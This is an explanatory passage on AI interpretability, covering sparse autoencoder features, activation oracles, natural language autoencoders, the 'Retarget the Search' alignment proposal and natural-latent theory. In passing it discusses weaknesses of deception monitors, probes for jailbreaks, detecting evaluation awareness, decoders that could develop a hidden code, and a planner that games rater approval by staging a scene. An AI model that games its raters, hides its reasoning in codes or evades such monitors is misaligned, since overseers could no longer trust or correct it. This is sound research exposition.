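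### From the Golden Gate Bridge to a steering test

Templeton's team at Anthropic trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65 per cent of the features were dead, meaning that no token in a sample of 10 million activated them.

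One feature in that dictionary became well known. Essentially all the passages that activated it most strongly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and passages about other landmarks activated it more weakly. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text, and to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so researchers have language models write the labels. A model reads passages that activate a feature, describes what they have in common, and uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on new passages. For the bridge feature, the team had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match with the proposed interpretation). The passages with strong activations all matched well.

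To test what the feature does, the team fixed it at a chosen value $\alpha$ while Claude was answering. As Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?*, this procedure keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the edit amounts to

$$\tilde x = x + \big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i .$$

With $\alpha$ at ten times the feature's usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The label therefore fits both what activates the feature and what the feature causes. But any reader can check whether a text mentions a famous bridge, just as they can check whether it has a conspiracy theorist's tone.

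### Naming a feature and choosing among its neighbours

Labelling is harder when several descriptions fit the same examples. Templeton and colleagues found another feature that was active on a Python program with a variable misspelt "rihgt". It could have been a feature for typing errors, for errors in Python, or for misspelt variables in any programming language. The feature was not active on the same misspelling in ordinary English, but it was active on misspellings in other programming languages and on division by zero and other invalid operations. The team labelled it "a broad variety of errors in code". When they increased the feature's activation while Claude read a correct program, Claude reported an error that didn't exist. When they decreased it on a faulty program, Claude predicted the output that a correct version would have produced.

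The researchers reached that label by thinking of cases where the candidate descriptions disagreed. An automatic labeller uses only the examples it is given. Suppose a feature represents bridges that are both well kept and sound, and the 20 reports that activate it most strongly all describe sound bridges. "Sound bridge" is then a natural label, and predicting activations on more reports of the same kind will seem to confirm it. Templeton and colleagues also found it much easier to check that a concept is present when its feature activates than to measure how reliably the feature activates when the concept is present. A label can pass the first check even if the feature fails to activate in most cases where the concept is present.

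Dictionary size also affects which concepts have their own features. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million-feature dictionary had two, and the largest had eleven with narrower meanings, an effect called feature splitting. With the largest dictionary, someone who wants a single feature for San Francisco has to choose one of the eleven or decide how to combine them.

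For safety, the choice of feature may depend on what a word covers. The dictionaries included features related to lying, deception and seeking power, but the team warn against reading too much into this, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. Whoever picks the "lying" feature has to distinguish these, probably by reading passages and judging which ones look like lies. The SAE's training used no human judgement $J$, but $J$ may now determine which feature stands for the target concept $C$.

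### Why a missing feature doesn't mean a missing concept

The first bridge feature, $f_1$, looks like a feature for sound steel because it is active on the bridge with peeling paint and inactive on the rusted one. But it is also inactive on the well-kept bridge, whose steel is sound, because $f_3$ already represents that bridge's steel and paint. A linear probe along (1, 0) would read 4 for the well-kept bridge. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate this effect, called feature absorption, with a feature for words that begin with "e" that is active on all of them except "elephant", because the feature for "elephant" already carries that information.

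The sparsity penalty can be lower when a specific feature absorbs a general one. Suppose "begins with e" and "elephant" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activations for the word "elephant" are their sum. Two separate features add 2 to the penalty, while one feature along the sum adds only its length, $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A monitor that relied on a general feature for deception could similarly miss a common kind of lie that had its own feature.

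Some concepts have no feature in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The team estimate that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would get its own feature only in a dictionary with about a billion live features. The model can still express a concept that lacks its own feature by combining other features. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together pick out New York City.

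The features an SAE finds also depend on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text usually had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on conversations did. SAEs leave part of the activations unexplained. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

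Nobody has a complete list of a real network's features to compare a dictionary with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested SAEs on artificial data built from features they had chosen, and the SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of them. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than this artificial data. Jørgensen and Hansen also cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that a dictionary lists the network's own concepts.

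### AxBench and the importance of the label

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two Gemma models, using 500 concepts taken from automatic labels for existing SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote responses that included it, and the team trained the other methods on 144 labelled examples. The detection tests included difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it was zero if any rating was zero.

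| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE feature that came with the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best fits the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

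The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing features by labelled examples instead of by their automatic labels raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries often contained a better detector for a concept than the feature named after it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss abstract concepts, which partly explains the poor results. But given labelled examples, a difference of means detected concepts better than the selected SAE features did, and counting words worked about as well as those features. The features chosen by examples were also slightly worse at steering than those chosen by label.

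Defenders of SAEs replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that choosing features more carefully closes most of the gap. In their experiments, the texts that activate a feature were a poor guide to whether it would steer well, and its effect on the model's output was a better one. This counts against the usual way of labeling features, which uses only the activating texts.

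Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with human ones. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features whose activity matched the tags. The tags are systematically incomplete, because people leave out secondary topics more often than they add irrelevant ones. For example, a post about applying for a PhD in Europe may have no "Europe" tag. The matching worked best with settings that favoured features active in much of a post. They suspect this is because these settings discount passing mentions.

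On several forums, the matched features steered about as well as LoRA, though less well than prompting. The comparison is uneven because the team kept only the 50 best matches, and prompting also improved with the simpler labels. Leaving out the measure of a feature's effect on the output made only a modest difference, which seems at odds with the finding by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov. This may be because human tags are good enough to identify useful features without that measure.

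Later studies have looked at how to choose among similar features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice, and that features close to a probe's direction often steer about equally well. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports that how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is partly predicts how much steering it needs. Both studies help to control behaviour, but neither addresses whether a feature's label describes the concept correctly.

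### DeepMind's negative results and the replies

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting when a user intends harm. In their 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on about 4,000 requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. They also made harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. For the final test, they used different datasets, jailbreaks and disguises.

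The ordinary linear probe, which could use every activation, was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of request. The researchers had expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to transfer better, because it would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns. But a probe using one SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data, and one using about 20 fit it but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new kinds of request. Training the SAE further on conversations closed roughly half the gap. Ordinary probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also transferred worse, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost relevant information.

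The SAEs did help the team find and remove accidental formatting differences between harmful and harmless requests, such as whether they ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues think they could have found these differences without SAEs, given more time. They leave open whether the SAE failed to find a concept of harmful intent or the model has no single concept of it. If the model has none, the successful probe combined several concepts. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

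*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that SAE probes did not consistently beat ordinary methods under difficult conditions. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team describe repeatedly getting promising results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. One result does favour SAEs. According to Sharkey and colleagues, Kantamneni's team found a single feature that was more accurate than the official labels on a standard language dataset. This is encouraging for anyone who distrusts human labels, but somebody still had to judge whether the feature or the labels were right.

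Sam Marks, who had earlier looked for truth directions with Max Tegmark, objected to the conclusions from DeepMind's test. He argued that even a perfect decomposition of a network might not make a probe with few features transfer better than an ordinary one, so the test is weak evidence about whether SAEs find real concepts. He preferred experiments in which people read the features' labels and decide which features a classifier may use.

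His main reason for wanting such tools is close to the problem of the vault, where there may be no data that separate a model that outputs what people believe from one that outputs what it represents itself. If the mechanism for each has recognisable features, a person could remove the mechanism for outputting what people believe without such data. Marks and co-workers had done something similar with a classifier that relied on gender when reading biographies. They removed the features that seemed to be about gender, without using labelled examples that isolated it. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, so he regards that task as easier than it first appeared.

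Another participant doubted that the problem would arise in practice, since researchers could put the effort they would spend on interpretability into collecting the data instead. That seems right for gender, but no amount of effort produces the missing label for a question that nobody can answer. In that case, however, the person choosing features also has to tell "what people think is correct" from "what is correct" using examples where, as far as anyone can tell, the two coincide.

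In the same discussion, a member of DeepMind's team compared SAEs to clustering, which can find useful patterns that may not be the network's "true" directions. On that view, SAEs are still good for generating hypotheses. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since turned from trying to understand whole models to methods it can test on concrete tasks.

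### Decoders that answer questions about activations

With an SAE, researchers name features after the SAE has found them. Another approach trains a language model to name concepts directly, by taking another model's activations as input and answering questions about them in ordinary words. Pan and co-workers called this task LatentQA in 2024. Early decoders performed narrow tasks, such as describing a model's representation of its user. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and co-workers trained a more general decoder that accepts any question.

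An activation oracle is a copy of the model being studied, with added weights that adapt it to the task. The researcher runs the original model on a text and records activations from one of its layers. The researcher then gives the oracle a question with a few placeholder positions and adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own at those positions. The oracle then generates its answer as usual.

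Its training combines the conversations from LatentQA, yes-or-no classification questions in words, and predicting the text just before or after the recorded activations. The prediction task needs no labels because the text supplies the answers, so it can use very large and varied datasets.

This training does not determine how the oracle reaches its answers. Suppose the original model reads a film review and the oracle has to say whether the review is positive. The oracle could read off the sentiment that the original model computed, or it could reconstruct the review from the activations and judge the sentiment itself. Both methods give the expected answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls the second method text inversion and says that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. The first method corresponds to the direct translator in the vault example, and the second to answering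 as an informed reader would.

An oracle that reads the original model's representation and one that reconstructs the input text and works out its own answer will differ when the model is wrong. If the model has read "22 + 59 = 91" and represents the sum as correct, the first oracle will report that. The second will do the arithmetic itself and answer that the sum is incorrect, which misreports what the model represents. The second oracle is of little use for finding hidden knowledge, because it can report only what a copy of the model could have worked out from the text.

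A better test is to ask the oracle about something that is in the model but not in the text, such as a secret word from the game Taboo, in which players hint at a word without saying it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained several oracles that differed only in whether their activations came from an ordinary model or from one fine-tuned on Taboo. It reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so a secret may still be in the model even if an oracle doesn't mention it.

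An oracle's own biases can also affect its answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to ask whether a model believed it was in an evaluation or in real use. The oracle tended to favour the last option, so the paper averaged its scores over both orders. If the score in favour of "evaluation" is 1.5 when that word comes last and −0.5 when it comes first, the average is 0.5, and the order shifts the score by 1 in either direction. Averaging removes this order effect, but not a bias that is present in both orders. For example, if the oracle treats any text with a multiple-choice question as a test, it will lean towards "evaluation" in both orders, whatever the original model believed.

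*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes several partial remedies, including better training conversations, activations from several layers and positions at once, text that the original model wrote, and adding the activations more strongly. Adding them more strongly gives the oracle a stronger signal, but doesn't by itself determine which of the two methods the oracle uses.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activations

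Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and co-workers introduced in 2026, try to tie the words more closely to the activations. They work like an SAE with an English description in place of the list of feature activities. One copy of the model, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation vector $h$ into a description $z$. A second copy, the reconstructor $R$, has to recover $h$ from the description alone. Training reduces

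$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h).$$

The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. The method needs no list of questions, so it can reveal something the researcher hadn't thought to ask about.

The reward depends only on whether $R$ can decode the description, so the two copies could develop a hidden code, as with the similar entries in the prize contest for eliciting latent knowledge. In practice, the descriptions start out as ordinary English because each network first trains on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), this step was added because training was unstable when both networks started as exact copies. The step also teaches the verbaliser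 to describe the text, as Claude would summarise it, before it learns to describe the activations.

The descriptions are informative, but they contain false statements about what the model has read. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of such errors did not fall during training. This may be because the loss penalises a false statement only if it makes the reconstruction worse. Suppose a passage is about a murder in Paris in 1925, and the verbaliser writes "1935". If the activations barely depend on the year, the mistake hardly changes the reconstructor's error, so training does little to correct it. Details that do affect the activations are more likely to be right, but a reader can't tell from the description which details those are.

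*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether such descriptions reveal things that a model can't or won't state when asked. In one test, Qwen3-8B reads English essays by native speakers of nine languages. The target is the writer's native language, which the corpus records, so nobody has to guess the label. To check that the knowledge is hidden, the researchers also ask Qwen3-8B directly, in 32 different wordings, giving it either the essay or descriptions of four to eight activations from its reading of the essay. If it does better with the descriptions, they must have made some information easier to find. That information could still be a clue in the writing, such as a typical grammatical mistake, rather than a conclusion the model had already drawn.

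### What a model is ready to put into words

A decoder that trains on examples can always learn to add something of its own. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, avoid a second model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how activations affect what the model eventually outputs, averaged over many contexts. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the result as a reading of which concepts the model is "poised to verbalize". (A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.)

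As a simplified example, suppose that raising an activation by 0.1 raises the later score of the word "fake" by 0.3 in one context and by 0.1 in another. The score's sensitivities to that activation are 3 and 1, which average 2. If the activation is 1.5 while the model reads a new text, it contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 to the reading for "fake", even if the model never writes the word. The names come from the model's vocabulary, and the model's own computation links them to the activations, so no labeller or decoder has to supply them.

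Gurnee and colleagues call the set of representations they find the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, which in one theory of the brain holds the small share of information that a person can report and reason about. In their invited commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the J-space in a band of the model's intermediate layers. The J-space is useful for finding concepts whether or not it has anything to do with consciousness.

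The lens works for that purpose only if the model is ready to express the concept. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that most of the brain's processing happens outside the workspace, and that people can't observe the circuits that adjust their posture. By the same comparison, most of a model's processing happens outside its workspace too. A fact about transistors that helps to predict the vault's camera footage, but that no person has a word for, might never appear in the J-space. And if the model is about to state a popular misconception, the lens may show the misconception.

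## Retargeting the search: a proposal that depends on shared concepts

Researchers who find a concept inside a network mostly use it to monitor the network or to steer its output. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth proposes making the concept the system's goal. He calls the strategy "Just Retarget the Search", and it has three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept for whatever it should pursue, such as human values or what the user intends.
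2. Find the general-purpose process that the system uses to search for plans.
3. Rewire that process so that it searches for plans that achieve the concept.

Suppose a system plans day trips, and training has led its planner to optimize for high ratings. A developer who found the system's concept of happiness could make that concept the planner's target instead.

Wentworth likes the idea mainly because it would remove the inner alignment problem, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its designers had in mind. The designers would set the goal directly, though they would still have to choose the right one. He expects the first step to be more like writing the target in terms of the system's own concepts than picking a concept from a list. Developers would probably also have to repeat the rewiring during training, before a half-formed search acquired a bad goal. He guesses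 that "user intention" or "human mimicry" would be easier to express than "human values". But a system that aims to mimic people has $J$ as its target by design.

### Two assumptions and how they could fail

The first assumption is that the system has an internal concept for the target. Wentworth bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different learners in the same environment end up with roughly the same concepts. The assumption would be false for happiness if a capable network represented only what people say about happiness, or if it spread the information so widely that only an elaborate decoder could recover it. Evidence that networks with different designs and training data divide up the same situations differently would count against the hypothesis in general.

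The second assumption is that the system develops a general-purpose search that can take different goals. Wentworth's follow-up essay, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), limits this to planning, excluding gathering information, updating models and carrying out plans. The search also doesn't have to solve every possible problem. To test the assumption, researchers could replace whatever seems to specify the goal and see whether the system plans competently for the new one. If it plans badly or keeps reverting to its old goal, the search is not retargetable in the way the proposal requires.

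Wentworth points out that if the first assumption is false, other plans that rely on interpretability could fail too. If the second is false, the system might not be very dangerous, but only if dangerous intelligence requires this kind of search.

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning AI systems that resemble the brain, supports a version for systems with an explicit value function. Such a system has a model that predicts what a plan would lead to and a separate function that scores the prediction. In a simple case the score is

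$$V = \sum_i v_i c_i,$$

where $c_i$ measures how strongly the predicted situation matches concept $i$, and $v_i$ is the value the system places on that concept. Developers would look for concepts in the model and set their values by hand.

Suppose a real picnic scores 0.9 for "people are happy" and 0.7 for "raters approve", while a picnic staged with actors scores 0.1 and 1.0. If training has set the weights on these two concepts to 0.2 and 1, the real picnic totals 0.88 and the staged one 1.02, so the system hires actors. If a developer then changes the weights to 1 and 0, the totals become 0.9 and 0.1, and the system chooses the real picnic.

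Byrnes lists several open problems. Developers have to decide which values to give to which concepts, and keep the system safe before it has learned the concepts they want it to pursue. The concepts may also break down when the system learns something new or thinks of an unusual plan. A system's own intentions may be especially hard to read, because researchers can't simply show it an example of an intention and see which neurons respond.

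### What survives in a box of gas

Natural abstraction is supposed to explain why real learners, unlike the simulated forest, have a variable for "tree". Wentworth's standard example is an ideal gas, a box of molecules that bounce off one another and the walls (*The Plan − 2025 Update*, 2025).

Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities. If the factor were ten, a measurement accurate to 20 decimal places would be useless after about 20 collisions, and a molecule of air collides billions of times a second. A superintelligence would have this problem too, because it couldn't measure the starting positions and velocities perfectly either. Collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box, and soon these three numbers are all an observer can use to predict the gas. This follows from the physics of the gas, so the abstraction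 is natural for a human, an alien or a machine.

### Natural latents and a biased coin

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this into a definition. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world that an observer can see, and let $\Lambda$ be a latent variable in the observer's model. $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that the parts are independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

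$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The second, redundancy, is that either part is enough to work out $\Lambda$. In practice it may leave a little uncertainty, so the condition becomes

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the average number of bits still needed to specify $\Lambda$. The temperature of a gas roughly satisfies both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in any reasonably large region of the box, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one region tell an observer nothing more about those in a distant region.

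For a worked case, suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that does so 10 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it ten times, then ten more. The latent is which coin it is. Without knowing the coin, an observer who sees nine heads in the first batch will expect many heads in the second. Once the observer knows the coin, the first batch is no help in predicting the second, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds almost exactly. After $k$ heads in ten flips, the odds in favour of the 90 per cent coin are

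$$9^k : 9^{10-k}.$$

Six heads already give odds of 81 to 1. Averaged over all outcomes, one batch leaves about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is.

Wentworth and Lorell use a harder example, a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Their character Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins within about 3 percentage points of fair, which make up about 6 per cent of the possibilities. For these coins the majority is close to a toss-up, and a toss-up would leave 1 bit of uncertainty.

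| Latent variable | Are the batches independent once it is known? | Does one batch reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the two coins | Yes | Almost always, with ten flips |
| The exact chance of heads | Yes | To within about 3 percentage points, with 1,000 flips |
| Whether most flips are heads | No | Usually, with 1,000 flips |

The last row fails mediation because "mostly heads" covers both 510 and 990 heads, so the number of heads in the first batch still helps to predict the number in the second. The exact chance of heads satisfies mediation but is hard to recover from one batch. Rounding it makes it easier to recover but leaves some dependence between the two batches. Most of the interesting natural latents are approximate in this way, and some pairs of observations have no natural latent.

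The definition also depends on which observations go into it. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two raters' verdicts on the same scene, and miserable people smiling for the camera fool both raters. The verdicts then remain related even when we know whether the people are happy. They become independent once we know how the scene looks, and either verdict reveals that. The natural latent over the ratings is therefore $J$. Happiness itself might be a natural latent over other observations, such as a person's diary and how well they sleep, but someone would have to show that.

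### What the 2025 theorem guarantees

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observations. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing what Bob's latent is. They assume that the two models make the same predictions about the observations, that Alice and Bob divide what they see into $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the same way, and that each latent satisfies mediation. Under these conditions, Alice can be sure if and only if her latent is natural.

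This works because Bob's latent must contain anything $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, and that includes Alice's latent, which can be read from either of them. For example, if Alice's latent is which coin came out of the bag, Bob's might be the coin and the day of the week, but he can always recover the coin from it.

Only natural latents have the guarantee. Bob's latent could be $X_1$, the full record of the first batch, which satisfies mediation because someone who already knows the first batch can't learn any more about it from the second. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also have used $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_2$ as well, which is the redundancy condition.

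When the latents are approximate, at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty remain about Alice's latent given Bob's, where $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the mediation error and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the redundancy error. This bound is about 0.005 bits for the coins in the bag and about 0.12 bits for Carol's majority and the coin's chance of heads.

However, the two models have to make the same predictions, and near agreement may not be enough. Suppose that in one model, two strings, each a million random bits long, are unrelated. In the other, they are identical, except for a 1 in $2^{50}$ chance that they are unrelated. If the first model is correct, the second model's predictions are worse by at most 50 bits over the two million bits of data. Yet only the second model has a million-bit latent that the strings share.

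The guarantee also doesn't limit how complicated the function from Bob's latent to Alice's can be. A molecule-by-molecule model of the forest can satisfy mediation, and the theorem then implies that the trees can be computed from it, but somebody still has to supply the rule for computing them. A proof that some function exists helps but isn't enough to retarget a search, because developers need the concept in a form they can find and connect to the search.

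Parts of the wider theory are still changing. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an error in a related result about constructing a new latent from an old one, as Lorell (2025) acknowledges in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The replacement proof uses a different measure of error, and Lorell and Wentworth were not sure whether to switch to that measure everywhere. The translation theorem doesn't appear to use the faulty result. Harwood reports in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that he and Gillen have also been trying to prove that whenever a natural latent involves some randomness, there is another, nearly as good, that can be computed exactly from the data.

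### Do networks converge on the same representations?

The theorem gives conditions for translation, but only experiments can show whether real learners meet them. Wentworth and Lorell find the everyday evidence encouraging. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they hear it. Researchers have also had some success merging separately trained networks.

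The best-known claim about convergence is the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even between image networks and text networks, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

One way to test this is to give two networks matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions, and list each item's nearest neighbours in each network's activation space. If three of the five photographs nearest to a picnic photograph match three of the five captions nearest to its caption, the overlap for that item is 0.6. Other measures compare the whole pattern of distances between items.

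Scores like these can be misleadingly high. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found that larger models and comparisons across many layers can inflate the raw scores. After the correction, the trend for larger models to be more similar largely disappeared for the global measures but remained clear for nearest neighbours. This means that larger networks agreed more on which items are close to each other, but not on how close they are.

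*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. It compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a global measure on which 1 means that two networks have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. Trained models scored 0.612 on average, while randomly initialised ones scored 0.864, so much of the similarity may come from the models' shared architecture. The similarity between trained models was concentrated in layers that process the input, before the model selects an answer, and was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Gröger's team found CKA unreliable without correction, so the comparison with untrained models may not be fair.

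*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", even between networks and the human brain, but sees no consensus on what the representations are converging towards. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives testable predictions from the hypothesis. For example, if brains share the same ideal representation, larger models and models trained on both images and text should match brain activity better. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation, and that researchers should look at how a system uses its representations to perform a task.

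The surviving result about neighbours modestly supports retargeting. It suggests that networks group many of the same things together, as we would expect if "dog" and "picnic" are natural abstractions. But two models that learn from human writing may also agree because they have both learned its mistakes, in which case they have converged on $J$.

### Concepts that may depend on having a human mind

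One reader of Wentworth's 2025 update accepts that natural abstractions exist, but thinks love, humour and probably consciousness are exceptions. People may find these concepts natural because of how human minds work, and an AI with a different kind of mind might not. The reader also thinks people's values develop, as they learn and reflect, in a way that depends on the design of the human mind, so connecting today's concepts to an AI's planner would not make its values develop in the same way. The developers would need an indirect target, such as what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. It is unclear why a system would form that concept unless someone taught it, or how to connect a planner to it.

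Another reader replied that having a concept and being able to point at it are separate requirements. A system with a humanlike mind would be more likely to have our concepts, but those concepts wouldn't necessarily be easier to find.

A model can probably learn how people use the word "humour" from its training text, whatever kind of mind it has, but its concept may still be imprecise. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) argues that systems learn representations only as precise as their training requires, so a network's concept of what we care about could be too fuzzy to use as a goal.

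### Is there a search to retarget?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts the second assumption. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he calls retargetable search a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with weak arguments in its favour. He argues that a system that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of the intelligence is in whatever proposed those plans, and changing how the system chooses among them may achieve little.

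Wentworth answers that a search doesn't have to try everything. A* search, a standard method for finding routes, ranks each partial route $n$ by

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g$ is the distance travelled so far and $h$ is an estimate of the distance left. In a maze, we can get $h$ by ignoring the walls. From a square 3 steps west and 4 steps south of the exit, the straight-line distance is 5, so after 6 steps the total is 11. If someone moves the exit, the same rule immediately gives a new estimate. Wentworth expects trained systems to have many shortcuts like this, which depend on the environment but not on the goal.

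Another commenter gives a counterexample from chess, in which Stockfish is retargeted from winning to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. Its search could use the new goal, but its fast rules for judging a position estimate the chance of winning, and its stored endgame results would be useless. Stockfish would have to learn new rules, which might take as much work as learning the original ones. The commenter concludes that a system that merely has a concept of human values would still need a lot of training to predict how its actions affect them, and until then would lose to more specialised systems.

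Wentworth agrees that specialised systems can be much faster, but thinks most of the risk comes from general ones. That's reasonable, but a general system can still be much better at some goals than others. People can pursue almost any goal, but they are better at seeking status than at building large cubes of iron, to use the commenter's example.

Shah and Wentworth made some progress by asking which search they would retarget. A planner breaks a problem into smaller ones and calls itself on each. Wentworth would change only the outermost call's goal, so that the system could still set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained system could work like this, though he still expected search to play a smaller role. He also asked why training would not already have put "reward" in that position, if a fixed goal there does no harm to the system's abilities. If it had, step three would mean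 replacing "reward" with another concept, but developers would have to do this before the system acted on the original goal.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) questions whether training produces such a planner. Evolution had to fit the instructions for a brain into a small genome, which favours compact, general methods. Current networks have far more parameters than they need, so they are under less pressure to find such methods. Wentworth's response again relies on general-purpose shortcuts and the usefulness of breaking problems into parts.

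Both sides also use humans as evidence. Wentworth mentions someone whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas, which suggests that human planning accepts new goals easily. A critic of the 2025 update agrees that people can take on a new goal for ten minutes at a time, but not for a lifetime. The critic imagines editing the brain of someone on a desert island so that they spend much of the next 50 years on one problem in number theory. That person would eventually ask why they were doing this, and an edit that stopped them from asking would probably damage the open-ended curiosity needed to solve the problem. On this view, a person's values are spread across habits, drives and principles, and no single place holds the ultimate goal.

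A defender replied that people can work out what they would do if they had different goals, and that these plans are not much worse than their real ones. An edit might keep that kind of reasoning going indefinitely. After a few hours' thought, the critic was somewhat more optimistic but still had not found a convincing way to make such an edit.

Shah also objects that retargeting needs very good interpretability tools, while some other schemes can use weak ones. In a debate between two AI systems, for instance, one could point to a few neurons as evidence that the other was thinking about making a pathogen. Identifying those few neurons wouldn't be enough for a developer to retarget the system's search.

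### When the planner searches for extreme cases

Even a successful edit could produce a dangerous system. The planner would look for whatever situation activates the chosen concept most strongly, so it could exploit the concept's rare errors, just as a search exploits errors in a reward model. Wentworth says he would not want to try the basic proposal on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He would prefer a target that fails gracefully, perhaps one that leaves the system willing to accept correction.

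The target also has to keep referring to diamonds as the system learns more, such as when it discovers what diamonds are made of. If "diamond" is a natural latent, a new model that meets the theorem's conditions still contains the information needed to identify diamonds. But the planner would still be connected to the old representation, and either the system or its developers would have to connect it to the new one.

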